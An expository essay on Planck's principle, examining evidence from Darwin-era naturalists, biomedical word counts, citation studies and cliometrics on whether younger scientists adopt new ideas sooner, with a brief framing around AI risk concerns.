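# Career stage and the adoption of new ideas about risk in science

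## Planck's claim and what career stage and adoption mean

Planck's principle is the idea that a science changes more because new people replace its practitioners than because those practitioners change their minds. It is named after the German physicist Max Planck (1858–1947), who stated it late in life. Most people now know it by the slogan "science advances one funeral at a time." Historians, sociologists and economists have since tested it on episodes from Darwin's theory of evolution to modern biomedicine. Anyone who wants a field to take up a new idea or heed a new warning has to decide whether to approach students, who may be more open, or professors, who have more power. Some AI researchers now face that choice because they believe advanced systems could be catastrophically dangerous and want their colleagues to take the danger seriously.

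### What Planck was complaining about

In *A Scientific Autobiography* (English edition, 1949), Planck wrote that a new truth wins "because its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" already knowing it, not because it persuades those opponents. He connected the remark with a dispute about heat, though popular retellings such as CAI's *Study* (2019), from a Massachusetts public radio station, connect it with Einstein's later resistance to quantum mechanics.

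Planck's doctoral thesis of 1879 concerned the second law of thermodynamics, the law that entropy increases in every natural process. None of his professors in Munich understood it, the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff disapproved of it, and Rudolf Clausius, whose work it extended, did not answer his letters. Later, the Energetics school argued that heat passing from a hot body to a cold one is just like a weight sinking. Planck thought the two processes differed in kind, because a sinking weight can in principle lift an equal weight, so that nothing is lost, but nothing can completely undo the flow of heat. He believed he had proved this, but he could not get a hearing against the authority of Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach.

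By Planck's account, Ludwig Boltzmann's argument settled the matter. Boltzmann derived the increase of entropy from the behaviour of atoms, and physicists came to accept the distinction Planck had fought for. Planck judged his own contribution "entirely superfluous".

This story fits poorly with the claim that new ideas win because their opponents die. Planck names no opponent whose death made any difference. Ostwald was only about five years older than Planck, while Boltzmann, whose theory won, was fourteen years older and died in 1906, before his opponents Ostwald, Helm and Mach. Planck also changed his own mind. He admits that he had been indifferent to atomic theory, and to some extent hostile, until his work on radiation drove him to Boltzmann's statistical method in 1900, when he was forty-two.

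Planck's German was also milder than the English translation. In the original sentence, quoted in Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth*, he used the verb *pflegt* ("tends to"), so he was describing a tendency rather than a law. In a second passage, reproduced by MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive at St Andrews, he wrote that an innovation "rarely" makes its way by converting opponents. He also wrote in the original German sentence that the rising generation has been made familiar with the new truth from the outset, a detail the English loses. That is a claim about teaching, and it could hold even if young minds were no more open than old ones.

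In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn quoted Planck's remark beside a similar one by Darwin but interpreted it differently. He argued that lifelong resistance does not violate scientific standards, because scientists who resist trust that the old framework (Kuhn's "paradigm") will eventually solve its remaining puzzles, and ordinary research would be impossible without that trust. He still thought most resisters could be persuaded, though some older ones might never change their minds.

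### Three claims in one sentence

Planck's sentence combines the claims that young scientists adopt new ideas sooner, that old scientists never convert, and that fields change as younger scientists replace older ones. Any one of these could be true even if the other two were false.

Faster adoption by the young, lifelong resistance by the old and change through replacement can each occur without the other two. If the thirty-year-olds in a field accept a theory within two years and the sixty-year-olds within six, the theory spreads to everyone without replacement. If established scientists hold out for life and train students who do the same, the young are no quicker to adopt and the field doesn't change. Replacement can also occur without an age difference, if fifty-year-olds from a neighbouring discipline enter the field faster than the incumbents change their minds, though some incumbents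 do. Something close to this may happen in practice. Nintil, a blog on how science works, describes a 2019 study in which Pierre Azoulay and colleagues followed subfields of the life sciences after the early death of an eminent scientist. The people who filled the gap came from other fields, and the blog points out that such newcomers need not be young.

There is a way to do the bookkeeping. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, borrowed an equation from evolutionary biology that splits any change in a population's average into the effect of arrivals, the effect of departures, and changes within the people who stay. For a field of constant size, and for the share of scientists who accept an idea, it comes to this:

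change in A = i(N − A) − e(L − A) + r × d

A is the share of the field that accepts the idea at the start. Newcomers make up a fraction i of the field, and a share N of them accept it. Leavers make up a fraction e, and a share L of them had accepted it. Those who stay make up a fraction r, and d is the rise in acceptance among them.

In a hypothetical field of 100 scientists, 20 accept a theory. Over a decade, 20 scientists retire, none of whom accept it, and 20 join, of whom 14 do. Among the 80 who stay, the number who accept it rises from 20 to 36. Acceptance across the field therefore rises from 20% to 50%. Of those 30 percentage points, newcomers account for 10, departures for 4 and changes of mind for 16. More than half of the increase comes from persuasion, even though Planck's principle would seem plausible to a visitor, because newcomers accept the theory more often than those who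 stayed (70% against 45%) and the retirees never accepted it.

Sobchuk and Beheim applied the method to 23,162 works of English-language fiction by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940. Turnover among authors changed the topics of novels more than individual authors did by changing their interests, and the arrival of new authors had almost twice as much effect as the departure of existing ones. This is weak evidence about scientists, because novelists don't have to revise their ideas in response to experiments. Sobchuk and Beheim's point about the scientific literature is more relevant. They think tests of Planck's principle disagree partly because some researchers have counted only arrivals as generational change and others only departures.

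### Who counts as young

Career stage is how far a scientist is into their working life. Researchers measure it by rank (student, postdoc, faculty) or by career age, the number of years since a scientist's first publication or doctorate. Career age differs from age in years. A cohort is a group of people who entered the field at about the same time, whatever their age.

Age, career age and time in a field usually go together, but not always. A physicist who moves into biology at forty-five may have a career age of twenty and no past in biology. Kuhn wrote that those who invent a new paradigm are usually "so young or so new to the crisis-ridden field" that they have little commitment to the old rules. If being new to a field is what makes scientists open to new ideas, a mid-career recruit from another discipline may be as open as a student.

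Researchers often use career age because publication databases supply it for millions of people. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, describes a study by Haochuan Cui and colleagues of 12.5 million scholars, which counted academic age from the first publication. It found that the works a scientist cites get older by about a month, on average, for each year of career. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging*, examined 206,130 scientists with careers of more than forty years. They counted a paper as disruptive when later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. Senior scientists wrote fewer such papers, but the chance of writing one that displaced earlier work and was not soon displaced itself rose from roughly 1% at the start of a career to about 2.2% by year forty.

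Those results bear on Planck's claim only indirectly because they concern the ideas scientists produce. A professor who has not written a disruptive paper in decades may still be quick to accept other people's new ideas. The sample of forty-year careers also leaves out everyone who quit earlier. More generally, comparing junior and senior scientists mixes the effects of aging with those of generation and of events at the time.

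### What it means to adopt an idea

Adoption has four senses, and a scientist can adopt an idea in one sense without the rest.

The simplest form of adoption is belief, as when a British naturalist of the 1860s read Darwin and came to accept that species evolve. Another is using the idea in papers, which is easier to observe from a distance. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, searched the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. A third is changing research topic, as when a geologist of the 1960s gave up work that assumed a fixed crust and began to study how the crust moves. A fourth is arguing for the idea publicly, in front of people who may object, as Boltzmann did in his heated exchanges with Ostwald.

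A scientist can take one side in a dispute without adopting its theory. Planck himself supported Boltzmann against the Energeticists, in a secondary role, while he still disliked the atomic theory on which Boltzmann's case rested.

The sacrifices and risks also depend on the form of adoption and the scientist's career stage. A doctoral student may use a new method because the head of the laboratory chose it, and private belief requires no sacrifice at any rank. Redirecting one's research can mean giving up years of accumulated expertise, which is a greater loss for a professor than for a student. Publicly advocating an unpopular idea puts a scientist's reputation at risk, and those without permanent jobs have more reason to fear that. Younger scientists could therefore lead in using new ideas in papers while older scientists lead in advocating them publicly.

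### Three ways to measure the link with age

Researchers report the connection between age and adoption as a difference in mean age, a share of variation explained, or a difference in the rate of adoption. One data set can look impressive on one of these and feeble on another. Here is an invented group of 100 scientists:

| | Accept the theory | Reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Aged 60 | 20 | 30 |

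Scientists who accept the new idea have a mean age of 42, and those who reject it have a mean age of 48. The adoption rate is 60% among young scientists and 40% among old ones, so the young are 1.5 times as likely to accept it.

The share of variation explained by age measures how much knowing scientists' ages reduces the error in predicting whether they accept an idea. If 60% of young scientists and 40% of old scientists accept it, and the two groups are the same size, the overall acceptance rate is 50%. With acceptance scored as 1 and rejection as 0, someone who knows only the overall rate would guess 0.5 for everyone, and the average squared error would be 0.25. Someone who also knows each scientist's age would guess 0.6 for the young and 0.4 for the old, and the error would fall to 0.24. Knowing age removes 0.01 of the 0.25, so it explains 4% of the variation.

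David Hull and colleagues (1978) studied how 67 scientists responded to Darwin. According to Nintil's summary, 50 of them had accepted evolution ten years after the *Origin of Species*. Those who had accepted it had a mean age of 39.6, against 48.1 for the holdouts, but age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance. Nintil also reports that a 2015 version of Packalen and Bhattacharya's work put the rate of citing new ideas at 22% for researchers just starting out and 15% for those forty years into a career.

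The share of variation that age explains is the right guide for guessing what one particular professor thinks, and a low share means that age is a poor clue. The difference in acceptance rates matters more for choosing which of two large groups to address. A gap of 60% to 40% would be well worth knowing about, even though age would explain only 4% of the variation. Rate can also mean how quickly people accept an idea, rather than whether they accept it at all. Among the scientists who accepted Darwin's theory, age made no apparent difference to how early they did so.

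### Ideas about danger

Plate tectonics and evolution are claims about how the world is. A risk paradigm is a field's shared view that its subject or products pose a certain kind of danger and that this should shape research, so adopting one means accepting an obligation as well as a forecast. Concern about advanced AI, meaning systems that could match or outdo people at most intellectual work, is a candidate risk paradigm. One part of it is loss of control, the fear that a very capable system will pursue aims its makers did not intend and resist correction. The problem of making AI systems pursue what people do intend is called alignment. Another part is misuse, the fear that a system will do exactly what its user wants when the user wants to build a biological weapon or cripple a power grid. Either might cause human extinction. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a similarly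 permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. A machine learning researcher can worry a good deal about misuse and think loss of control far-fetched, so researchers' answers to a survey question about one reveal little about their views on the other.

### The positions

Researchers hold roughly three views on how career stage affects the adoption of new ideas in science generally. One is that newcomers adopt first, because they are less committed to the old view and learn the new one as they train. Another is that age explains little, because scientists of every age mostly respond to the same evidence at about the same time. The third is that established scientists lead or block change, because they risk least by backing an unorthodox idea and are best able to keep one out.

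## The view that newer scientists adopt new ideas first

In the 1780s, most chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier attacked this theory, but he did not expect to convert them quickly. "The human mind gets creased into a way of seeing things," he wrote, in a passage that Nintil's *Age and science* quotes. He took comfort in the young people who were starting to study chemistry without prejudice, and in the mathematicians and physicists who came to it from outside.

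The modern version of this view is a weaker claim than Planck's sentence. Its holders, many of them economists and sociologists, can accept that old scientists change their minds. They claim only that, given the same evidence, people who have spent less time in a field tend to take up a new idea sooner, because they have less to lose by switching and more time to benefit from it. Lavoisier's physicists would count as newcomers whatever their age.

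The view also doesn't depend on mental decline, because its main mechanisms would make a fifty-year-old slower to adopt new ideas even with the brain of a twenty-five-year-old. *The combined effects of age and seniority on research performance* (2018), a study of full professors, cites research suggesting that the mental abilities scientists need don't decline much until about the age of 80, when most have retired. Nintil prefers the evidence that fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, starts to fall in people's thirties.

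### Why switching is cheaper early on

A scientist's skills become less useful when a field changes direction. Callaway (2015), in *Young scientists go for fresh ideas*, quotes the Cornell physicist Paul Ginsparg, who estimated that biomedical researchers in some areas could need about two years to master unfamiliar ideas and "retool a lab". A doctoral student would spend those years learning methods anyway, so learning the new one instead of the old one takes almost no extra time. The head of a laboratory has to find the time among grant applications, administration and reviewing, and gives up two years of work with methods that already produce results.

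The American economists Paula Stephan and Sharon Levin, who studied aging scientists in the early 1990s, also considered how long a scientist has to recover that cost. Economists call a person's knowledge and skills human capital because people invest in them and collect the returns over the rest of their working lives. A scientist closer to retirement has fewer years left to collect those returns.

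A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that retooling takes two years, in which a scientist produces nothing, and that afterwards her yearly output is higher by a fraction g than it would have been with the old methods. If she has T years left, she loses two years of output and gains g × (T − 2), so retooling pays only if

g > 2 / (T − 2)

A scientist with 40 years left in her career needs an improvement of about 5% to make an invention worth learning. With 20 years left she needs 11%, with ten years 25%, and with five years 67%. The same invention can therefore be worth learning for a postdoc but not for her supervisor, even if both think it equally promising.

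The calculation assumes that scientists care only about their own output, but many people in their sixties learn things for pleasure or for their students' sake. The hurdle hardly moves for the first twenty years of a career and then climbs steeply, so if the time left were all that mattered, willingness to try new ideas would stay fairly steady well into middle age and drop sharply near retirement. A decline that began soon after the first paper would need another cause, such as reluctance to give up skills or a reputation.

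Reputation slows the adoption of new ideas because a scientist's standing rests on particular past work. The sociologist James Evans, whom Steimer interviewed, compares eminent scholars to aging musicians whose fans want to hear the old hits. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) had already looked for this effect in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, an early version of their study of 12.5 million scholars. They compared scientists whose most cited paper came in the first five years of their career with those whose most cited paper came after twenty. Both groups cited older and older literature over time, but those with early success did so faster. This fits Evans's account, but scientists with an early hit can also keep citing that paper, which would raise the age of their references even if they weren't reluctant to learn.

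Training is a different kind of mechanism because it requires no openness. Planck alluded to it in his German sentence. A student who learned about oxygen from Lavoisier's textbook never had to give up phlogiston. Such early learning lasts. Evans's group found that the paper a scientist cites most often was typically published two years before that scientist's own first paper, according to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service. This attachment makes scientists look up to date at twenty-eight and old-fashioned at fifty-eight, though they have not changed. Students can absorb a new idea this way only if someone is already teaching it.

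The remaining mechanism is that newcomers have no published positions to defend. Cui, Wu and Evans tested it with software that sorted 236 million citations in 31 million papers by purpose, and they treated citations that contrast or compare as criticism. The share of papers with at least one such citation rose by about 15% over thirty years of career, and critical citations went disproportionately to younger scholars. Evans told Steimer that older scientists "are largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". The citation data are weaker evidence than this suggests, because a sentence that compares two measurements of the same quantity counts as criticism even if none was intended, and a scientist with thirty years of results has more of them to compare.

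Commitments to people may matter as well as commitments to theories. *Serendipity in Science* (2023) examines a change in cataloguing rules that rearranged university library shelves, leading scientists to come across journals they had not been looking for. After the change, scientists with a lower career age published more work that displaced earlier literature. The proposed reason is that they had fewer standing collaborations and could more easily pursue a chance discovery with someone new. But the paper uses career age as a stand-in for openness, so the result would look the same if younger scientists had more free time.

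### New words in biomedical papers

The economists Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya have tested the view most directly. They wanted to know who tries out new ideas, including other people's, because they think a field advances only when enough scientists test an idea and find it useful.

They began with MEDLINE, an index of biomedical research that held more than 21 million articles published since 1946. Their program extracted every string of one, two or three words from each title and abstract, recorded the year each string first appeared, and counted how often it appeared afterwards. They used the year to date each idea and the count to measure its eventual popularity. The most popular was "polymerase chain reaction", a technique for copying DNA, which occurred in more than 176,000 titles or abstracts.

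For each year from 1946 to 2011, they then ranked articles by whether the authors were early users of the strings that became popular. An abstract that mentioned the polymerase chain reaction would have counted as early in 1988 but not in 2005. To study career stage, they took papers from 1980 to 2008 and used each author's career age, since they did not have birth dates.

According to the working paper, as quoted in the American magazine Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, the probability of trying out a new idea peaks for only a few years after a scientist's first paper and then "declines steadily". Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015) puts the favourable period at the first ten to fifteen years of a career. That timing fits the loss involved in giving up skills, and the fading of what scientists learned in training, better than it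 fits the argument about years left before retirement, which predicts a late, steep fall.

The very newest scientists were an exception. They tried new ideas less often than colleagues a few years ahead of them, probably because first papers often finish a project that a supervisor designed some years earlier. If so, scientists try new ideas most often when they are free to choose their own projects and do not yet have much to lose.

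Career stage is a weak predictor of whether a paper tries new ideas. In 2015, 22% of beginners' papers did so, compared with 15% of papers by scientists forty years into their careers, which made beginners' papers about one and a half times as likely to try new ideas. But most papers at every career stage did not try them, and in a pool with equal numbers of papers from the two groups, knowing which group a paper came from would reduce the squared error in guessing whether it tried a new idea by less than 1%.

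Biomedical papers usually have several authors. The first does most of the work and the last tends to be the supervisor, so Packalen and Bhattacharya also compared pairings of first and last authors. Young first authors paired with mid-career last authors tried new ideas most often. According to a graph in Callaway's article, the best pairings tried new ideas in more than 23% of their papers, and the worst in less than 17%. Packalen and Bhattacharya interpreted this as evidence for the old picture of a bold young scientist with a wise mentor, and Packalen said that the young "need some mentorship".

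The pairing result complicates the claim that young scientists adopt new ideas first, because the text of a paper does not show who had the idea of using the new method. A student may have persuaded a hesitant professor to use it, or a professor of forty-five may have decided to move the laboratory into a new area and hired a student to do the work.

Connections also affect who adopts a new idea. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, a study of biomedical researchers, found that scientists close to an innovator in the network of colleagues adopt young innovators' ideas most, while more distant scientists adopt those of mid-career innovators most. A newcomer may therefore need a better-known partner to spread an idea beyond the people who know the newcomer.

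Packalen and Bhattacharya also took their results as evidence against a common defence of tenure, that it frees senior scientists to take risks. In their data, senior scientists were keener on new ideas only when they worked with younger colleagues. This is a weak test because tenure and long careers go together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The magazine's report also included a counterexample, the physicist Sylvester James Gates. He wrote MIT's first doctoral thesis on supersymmetry, a theory that pairs the known particles with undiscovered partners. He said he took that risk because he "had nothing to lose", and that he was taking risks again, in what he expected to be his last decade of work, because his position was secure.

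Ginsparg raised a different objection, that established researchers might fit a new idea into a framework they already had and mention it in the body of the paper instead of the abstract. A search of titles and abstracts would then miss it, making the gap between young and old researchers look wider than it was. A full-text search would show whether this had happened.

### Disruption, novelty and nostalgia

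Packalen and Bhattacharya covered one branch of science, but *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation*, by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans (*Science*, May 2026), covers all of them. Its sample is 12.5 million scholars who published between 1960 and 2020 and had at least three publications each. Cui and colleagues suspected that earlier studies of age and creativity disagreed because researchers had mixed two kinds of creativity, disruption and novelty, so they measured the two separately.

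Disruption is the replacement of established ideas by new ones. The authors measured it with an index that sorts the papers that came after a given paper. Let a be the number of later papers that cite it and none of the works in its reference list, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the works in its list. Then

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

If 30 later papers cite a paper but not its sources, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only the sources, D is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score is supposed to mean that later authors no longer need the work the paper was built on. Novelty means connecting ideas that nobody had connected before, and the researchers measured it by how far a paper's reference list combines literatures that other scientists rarely cite together.

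As scientists' careers went on, their papers became less disruptive but more novel. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of forty years or more, the probability of producing a paper in the most disruptive tenth was about a quarter for early-career researchers and dropped sharply with career age in all seven broad fields studied. Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time* recounts the study's explanation that someone who has built on an idea for decades finds it hard to replace, but is well placed to notice a link between two established ideas.

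They call the other main result, that the age of the work a scientist cites rises by a month each year, the nostalgia effect. The 2022 version gives more detail, based on 1.1 million scientists who published for at least twenty years. The average cited work was eight years old at the start of a career and twelve years old after forty years. The share of references at least ten years old rose from 25% to 40%.

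Four years is a noticeable shift, but it is smaller than the difference between disciplines. Mathematicians cited work that was 12.7 years old on average, compared with 7.1 years for computer scientists. A paper's subject is therefore a better guide to how recent its sources are than its author's career stage.

Other data partly support this. Gingras, Larivière and colleagues (2008), in *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns*, used the actual ages of 6,388 professors in Quebec and found that they began to rely more on older literature at about forty. But Milojević (2012), in *How Are Academic Age, Productivity and Collaboration Related to Citing Behavior*, studied 21,562 authors in astronomy, mathematics, robotics, ecology and economics and found that senior researchers re-cited references in later papers about as often as junior ones did. Her result is compatible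 with a rise in the age of references, but it is some evidence against the idea that senior scientists recycle a fixed list.

Cui and colleagues also found that senior colleagues and reviewers influence young scientists to cite older work. They compared early drafts with the published versions of the same papers, and looked at citations within research groups. The difference between career stages would therefore probably be larger if senior colleagues and reviewers had less influence on what young scientists cite.

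Baten (2025) analysed more than 28 million articles from 1971 to 2020 and found that teams with a larger share of beginners wrote more disruptive papers, meaning papers that others cite in place of their sources. Disruption was high when beginners worked with other early-career scientists or with co-authors who had written disruptive papers before. Packalen and Bhattacharya's best pairing, by contrast, needed a mid-career supervisor. The two results are compatible because using a new technique well takes equipment and experience, which writing a disruptive paper may not.

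### Objections to the disruption index

The main published criticism of the *Science* paper is about the disruption index, which it uses as its measure. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argue that nobody has shown why citing a paper without its sources should mean that the paper overturned anything. People cite for many reasons, including habit, persuasion and convenience. The index also does not account for scale. If only three later papers count towards a paper's score, two citing it without its sources and one citing it with them, the paper scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. That is higher than the score of the imaginary paper above with forty citations.

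Larrègue and Gingras then used Cui and colleagues' own data to challenge their claim that countries with young scientific workforces, such as China and India, tend to produce more disruptive work. By the same measure, the most disruptive countries were Iraq, where 57.5% of articles had a positive score, and Nigeria, with 56%. China's figure was 26.9%, although authors in all three countries had an average career age of between 5.2 and 5.5 years. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect the citing habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or the replacement of international references by local ones.

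This weakens the comparison of countries more than the comparison of career stages, because scientists who stay in one country don't take on another country's citing habits as they age. A more serious problem for the career result is that reference lists have grown longer over the decades. The longer a later paper's list, the more likely it is to include one of the earlier paper's sources, so scores tend to fall over time whoever the author is. Since a scientist's career age rises by one year every calendar year, any study that follows long careers has to remove this trend before attributing the remaining change to aging.

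In 1994, American universities lost the power to make professors retire at a set age. Cui and colleagues argued that this made American scientists cite older literature than British ones, a claim Larrègue and Gingras also rejected. The difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. References in both countries had been getting older since long before 1994, and in a second database the averages for 1995 to 2024 were almost identical, at 10 years for the United States and 9.9 for Britain. Human capital theory also gives reason to doubt the claim, because it predicts that professors who no longer have to retire at seventy will be more willing to learn at sixty, since they have more years to benefit from what they learn. If the change did make American references older, the most likely reason is that more old scientists stayed, not that each one became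 more conservative.

*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) examines almost 13 million publications from 1945 to 2015. It separates work that founds a line of research from work that generalises, meaning that it puts existing results into a form that researchers elsewhere can use. All four of its measures fell with authors' academic age, and the two closest to the disruption index fell most. So the decline does not depend on one formula, but a good part of it may be a decline in generalising work, not in the overthrow of old theories.

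None of these critics disputes that younger scientists cite differently. Larrègue and Gingras accept it as the only thing the data establish, and eighteen years earlier Gingras had reported the turn to older literature among Quebec's professors.

### Young, or only new?

Lavoisier grouped physicists with the young because both were new to chemistry. Two members of the *Science* team have since tested a similar idea. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) asked whether the work of scientists who keep moving into new fields becomes less disruptive.

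They measured movement by how the number of fields F in which a scientist has published grows with the number of papers N, and found that it roughly follows F ~ N^β. A higher β means that a scientist moves into new fields faster. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so his number of fields grew by a factor of about 1.65 each time his output doubled. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, who had a β of 0.23, the factor was only about 1.17.

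Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years, disruptive papers became rarer with career age in every group. But the quarter with the highest β, the wanderers, remained more likely to write them than the quarter with the lowest, the specialists. Late in their careers, the wanderers were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper as the specialists had been at the start. The wanderers also relied less on the literature they had read as students, but they published fewer papers a year.

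If the result holds, newness to a field explains some of what has been attributed to age. But the study relies on the same disputed index, and people who keep changing fields may have been more adventurous from the start. The same tendency could explain why Cui, Wu and Evans found in 2022 that scientists who changed topics, moved to new institutions or worked with younger co-authors cited newer literature. They wrote that they could not identify the causes.

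### Using an idea without believing it

Packalen and Bhattacharya counted words and Cui and colleagues counted citations, but neither team asked scientists what they believed. This hardly matters for many of the ideas in MEDLINE. A biologist can start copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction without giving up an earlier belief, and because the technique works, she only has to decide whether it is worth learning. Chemists who accepted Lavoisier's account of burning, however, had to conclude that they had been wrong about phlogiston for years.

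Word counts can also misrepresent what scientists believe. An abstract attacking a fashionable hypothesis uses its name, just as a supportive one does. A professor may accept a theory but keep publishing in the old vocabulary because the theory has no bearing on the current project. If older scientists do this more than younger ones, word counts will make them look more resistant to new ideas than they are.

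Another limit is that Packalen and Bhattacharya concentrated on ideas that had "stood the test of time", to make sure that young scientists weren't merely following fashions. This part of their analysis therefore cannot show how the young respond to ideas that turn out to be wrong. Scientists at the time do not know which ideas will last. A young biologist who took up a dozen new ideas in the 1980s, ten of which are now forgotten, would count here only as an early user of the other two.

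## The view that age explains little

Word counts and citations don't establish what a scientist believed. To find out, researchers have to read what each scientist wrote and note whether and when they changed their mind. This is slow, so studies that do it cover dozens of people rather than millions of papers. But they come closer to what Planck was describing, because they follow theories that scientists fought over.

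Scientists' reactions to the *Origin of Species* did not divide neatly by age, although Darwin and his ally Thomas Huxley expected age to matter. Nintil quotes Darwin looking to "young and rising naturalists" to judge the book fairly, and Huxley remarking that someone ought to strangle men of science at sixty, before they could obstruct new truths. The geologist Charles Lyell was sixty-two when the *Origin* appeared in 1859 and had argued against the transformation of species for more than twenty-five years, but he changed his mind in the late 1860s. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was thirty-five in 1859, and he spent much of his remaining life arguing that the Earth was too young for evolution by natural selection.

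Lyell knew the fossils and was Darwin's friend, while Thomson's objection came from the physics of cooling bodies. People who think age explains little would say that these facts explain the two men's responses far better than their ages do. *Youth and Scientific Innovation* (Rappa and Debackere, 1992), a paper on neural network researchers published in *Minerva* in 1993, sets out the general argument that scientists' responses depend on things that go with age, such as preconceptions about theory and method, professional standing, specialised interests and loyalty to a school of thought, and not on age itself.

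The economists who expect the young to adopt first could agree with most of that, since they attribute older scientists' resistance to skills that would lose value and reputations at stake, not to cognitive decline. The two sides disagree about how closely these things follow career stage. The closer the link, the better time in a field predicts how someone will respond to a new theory. It is a poor predictor if a specialist of thirty can be as committed to the old view as one of sixty.

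### Evidence and colleagues

Age could also matter little because scientists influence each other. The American economist Arthur Diamond, who wrote several of the studies of age and theory choice, describes a model of this influence in his survey *Economics of Science* (2008). In the model, by William Brock and Steven Durlauf, scientists value agreeing with their colleagues as well as being right, and a field can still make progress.

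A simplified model with invented numbers shows what this does to age differences. Suppose a field has equal numbers of young and old scientists. Each accepts a theory once the strength of the evidence, e, plus half the share of the field that already accepts it, A, passes a personal threshold. The thresholds of the young are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those of the old from 0.1 to 1.1, so the old are somewhat harder to convince. Then

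share of the young who accept = e + A/2

share of the old who accept = e + A/2 − 0.1

and averaging the two gives A = 2e − 0.1. With evidence of 0.3, 55% of the young and 45% of the old accept the theory. With evidence of 0.5, the figures are 95% and 85%. The old are always ten points behind, but the extra evidence moves both groups by forty points, twice what it would do if nobody listened to colleagues. A historian who looked back at this field would probably say that the evidence won, and that age was a detail.

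Some differences that look like age differences have another cause. At the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, first-time grant applicants have at times succeeded less often than established ones, but Nintil points out that the gap does not appear when one sorts applicants by age. Of the first-time applicants for the agency's standard research grant, 15.7% were over fifty-five. First-time applicants lacked practice in writing applications and knowledge of what reviewers liked.

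### British scientists and the *Origin of Species*

The philosopher of biology David Hull, Peter Tessner and Diamond published the best-known test of Planck's principle in *Science* in 1978. They used British scientists' written opinions to establish whether, and in what year, each one accepted evolution in the decade after 1859. Accepting evolution did not require accepting natural selection, and many naturalists of the 1860s agreed that species had changed but doubted Darwin's explanation of how.

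According to Nintil's summary, 50 of 67 scientists had accepted evolution after ten years. The 17 who had not were 8.5 years older on average, but age explained less than 10% of the variation.

Popular accounts of the study by Hull and his colleagues contradict each other. Some writers cite it as confirming Planck, with a gap of about ten years between believers and doubters. Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, cites it as a refutation in which age "had no influence", and gives the number of scientists as 78. The accounts differ because some consider whether scientists accepted evolution and others consider how soon. According to a scholarly summary quoted in a LessWrong comment, *I've seen one paper arguing against Planck's claim*, scientists who still rejected evolution after 1869 were almost ten years older than those who had accepted it, but among those who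 had accepted it by then, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so. The summary describes the study as finding "weak support" for Planck's principle.

A gap of 8.5 years and a share of less than 10% may also seem to conflict. They don't, because ages within each group varied by decades. When a group splits into two camps, the share of variation that age explains is

p × (1 − p) × gap² / V

where p is the proportion who accept and V is the variance of everyone's ages. Here that comes to 0.746 × 0.254 × 8.5² / V, or 13.7/V. If the ages had a standard deviation of 12 years, which is plausible for working scientists from their twenties to their seventies, V is 144 and age explains 9.5%.

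As a rough estimate, a straight line fitted to the same figures falls by about 1.1 percentage points for each year of a scientist's age. It puts acceptance by 1869 at about 88% for scientists who were thirty when the *Origin* appeared and 54% for those who were sixty, a difference most people would call large.

The estimate is uncertain because there were only 17 holdouts. A conventional margin of error puts the age gap anywhere between about 2 and 15 years. If three of the 17 had been seventy, leaving them out would cut the gap by more than half. Hull and his colleagues' data are therefore compatible with older scientists having a strong tendency to resist or hardly any.

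### Economic historians and cliometrics

Diamond ran a similar test on his own profession. Cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study the past, arose in the United States in the late 1950s and divided economic historians for years. For *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980), he went through a 1977 directory of members of the Economic History Association, stopping at the 117th person for "no special reason". He recorded when each person was born and received a doctorate, and classified each as a cliometrician or not.

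Later-born members were statistically significantly more likely to be cliometricians, but year of birth explained less than 10% of the variance. It probably explained at least about 3%, because a much weaker relationship would not normally reach significance among 117 people.

Two features of the sample probably made age look less important than it was. First, Diamond's sample dates from 1977, some twenty years after cliometrics began. An economic historian who was fifty at the start would have been about seventy by then, and many of that generation, the people Planck was complaining about, had presumably retired, left the association or died. Second, the founders of cliometrics had grown older. Douglass North, who later shared a Nobel prize for this kind of work, turned fifty-seven that year, so he counts as an older scientist who accepted the new approach.

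The case also shows how training can matter more than age. A historian cannot estimate the effect of railways on economic growth without knowing some economics and statistics. Someone who earned a history doctorate in 1970 may have lacked this knowledge, while a colleague twenty years older with an economics degree already had it. Diamond's classification of historians as cliometricians is closer to a measure of who used the new methods than of who believed in them, and a traditional historian might have thought the methods sound without being able to apply them.

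Diamond also studied the acceptance of the theory of marginal utility, which holds that a good's value to a person depends on what one more unit would add. He took his sample from a list of economists who had accepted the theory, and judged the result of questionable value. The sample was small, and he could not establish when each economist had accepted the theory. The economists were also between four and thirty-four years old when the theory appeared in 1871, so the sample included no old people who might have resisted it. In the same note he mentions an unpublished study by David Levy of the theory that wage demands cause inflation, whose results went against Planck's principle.

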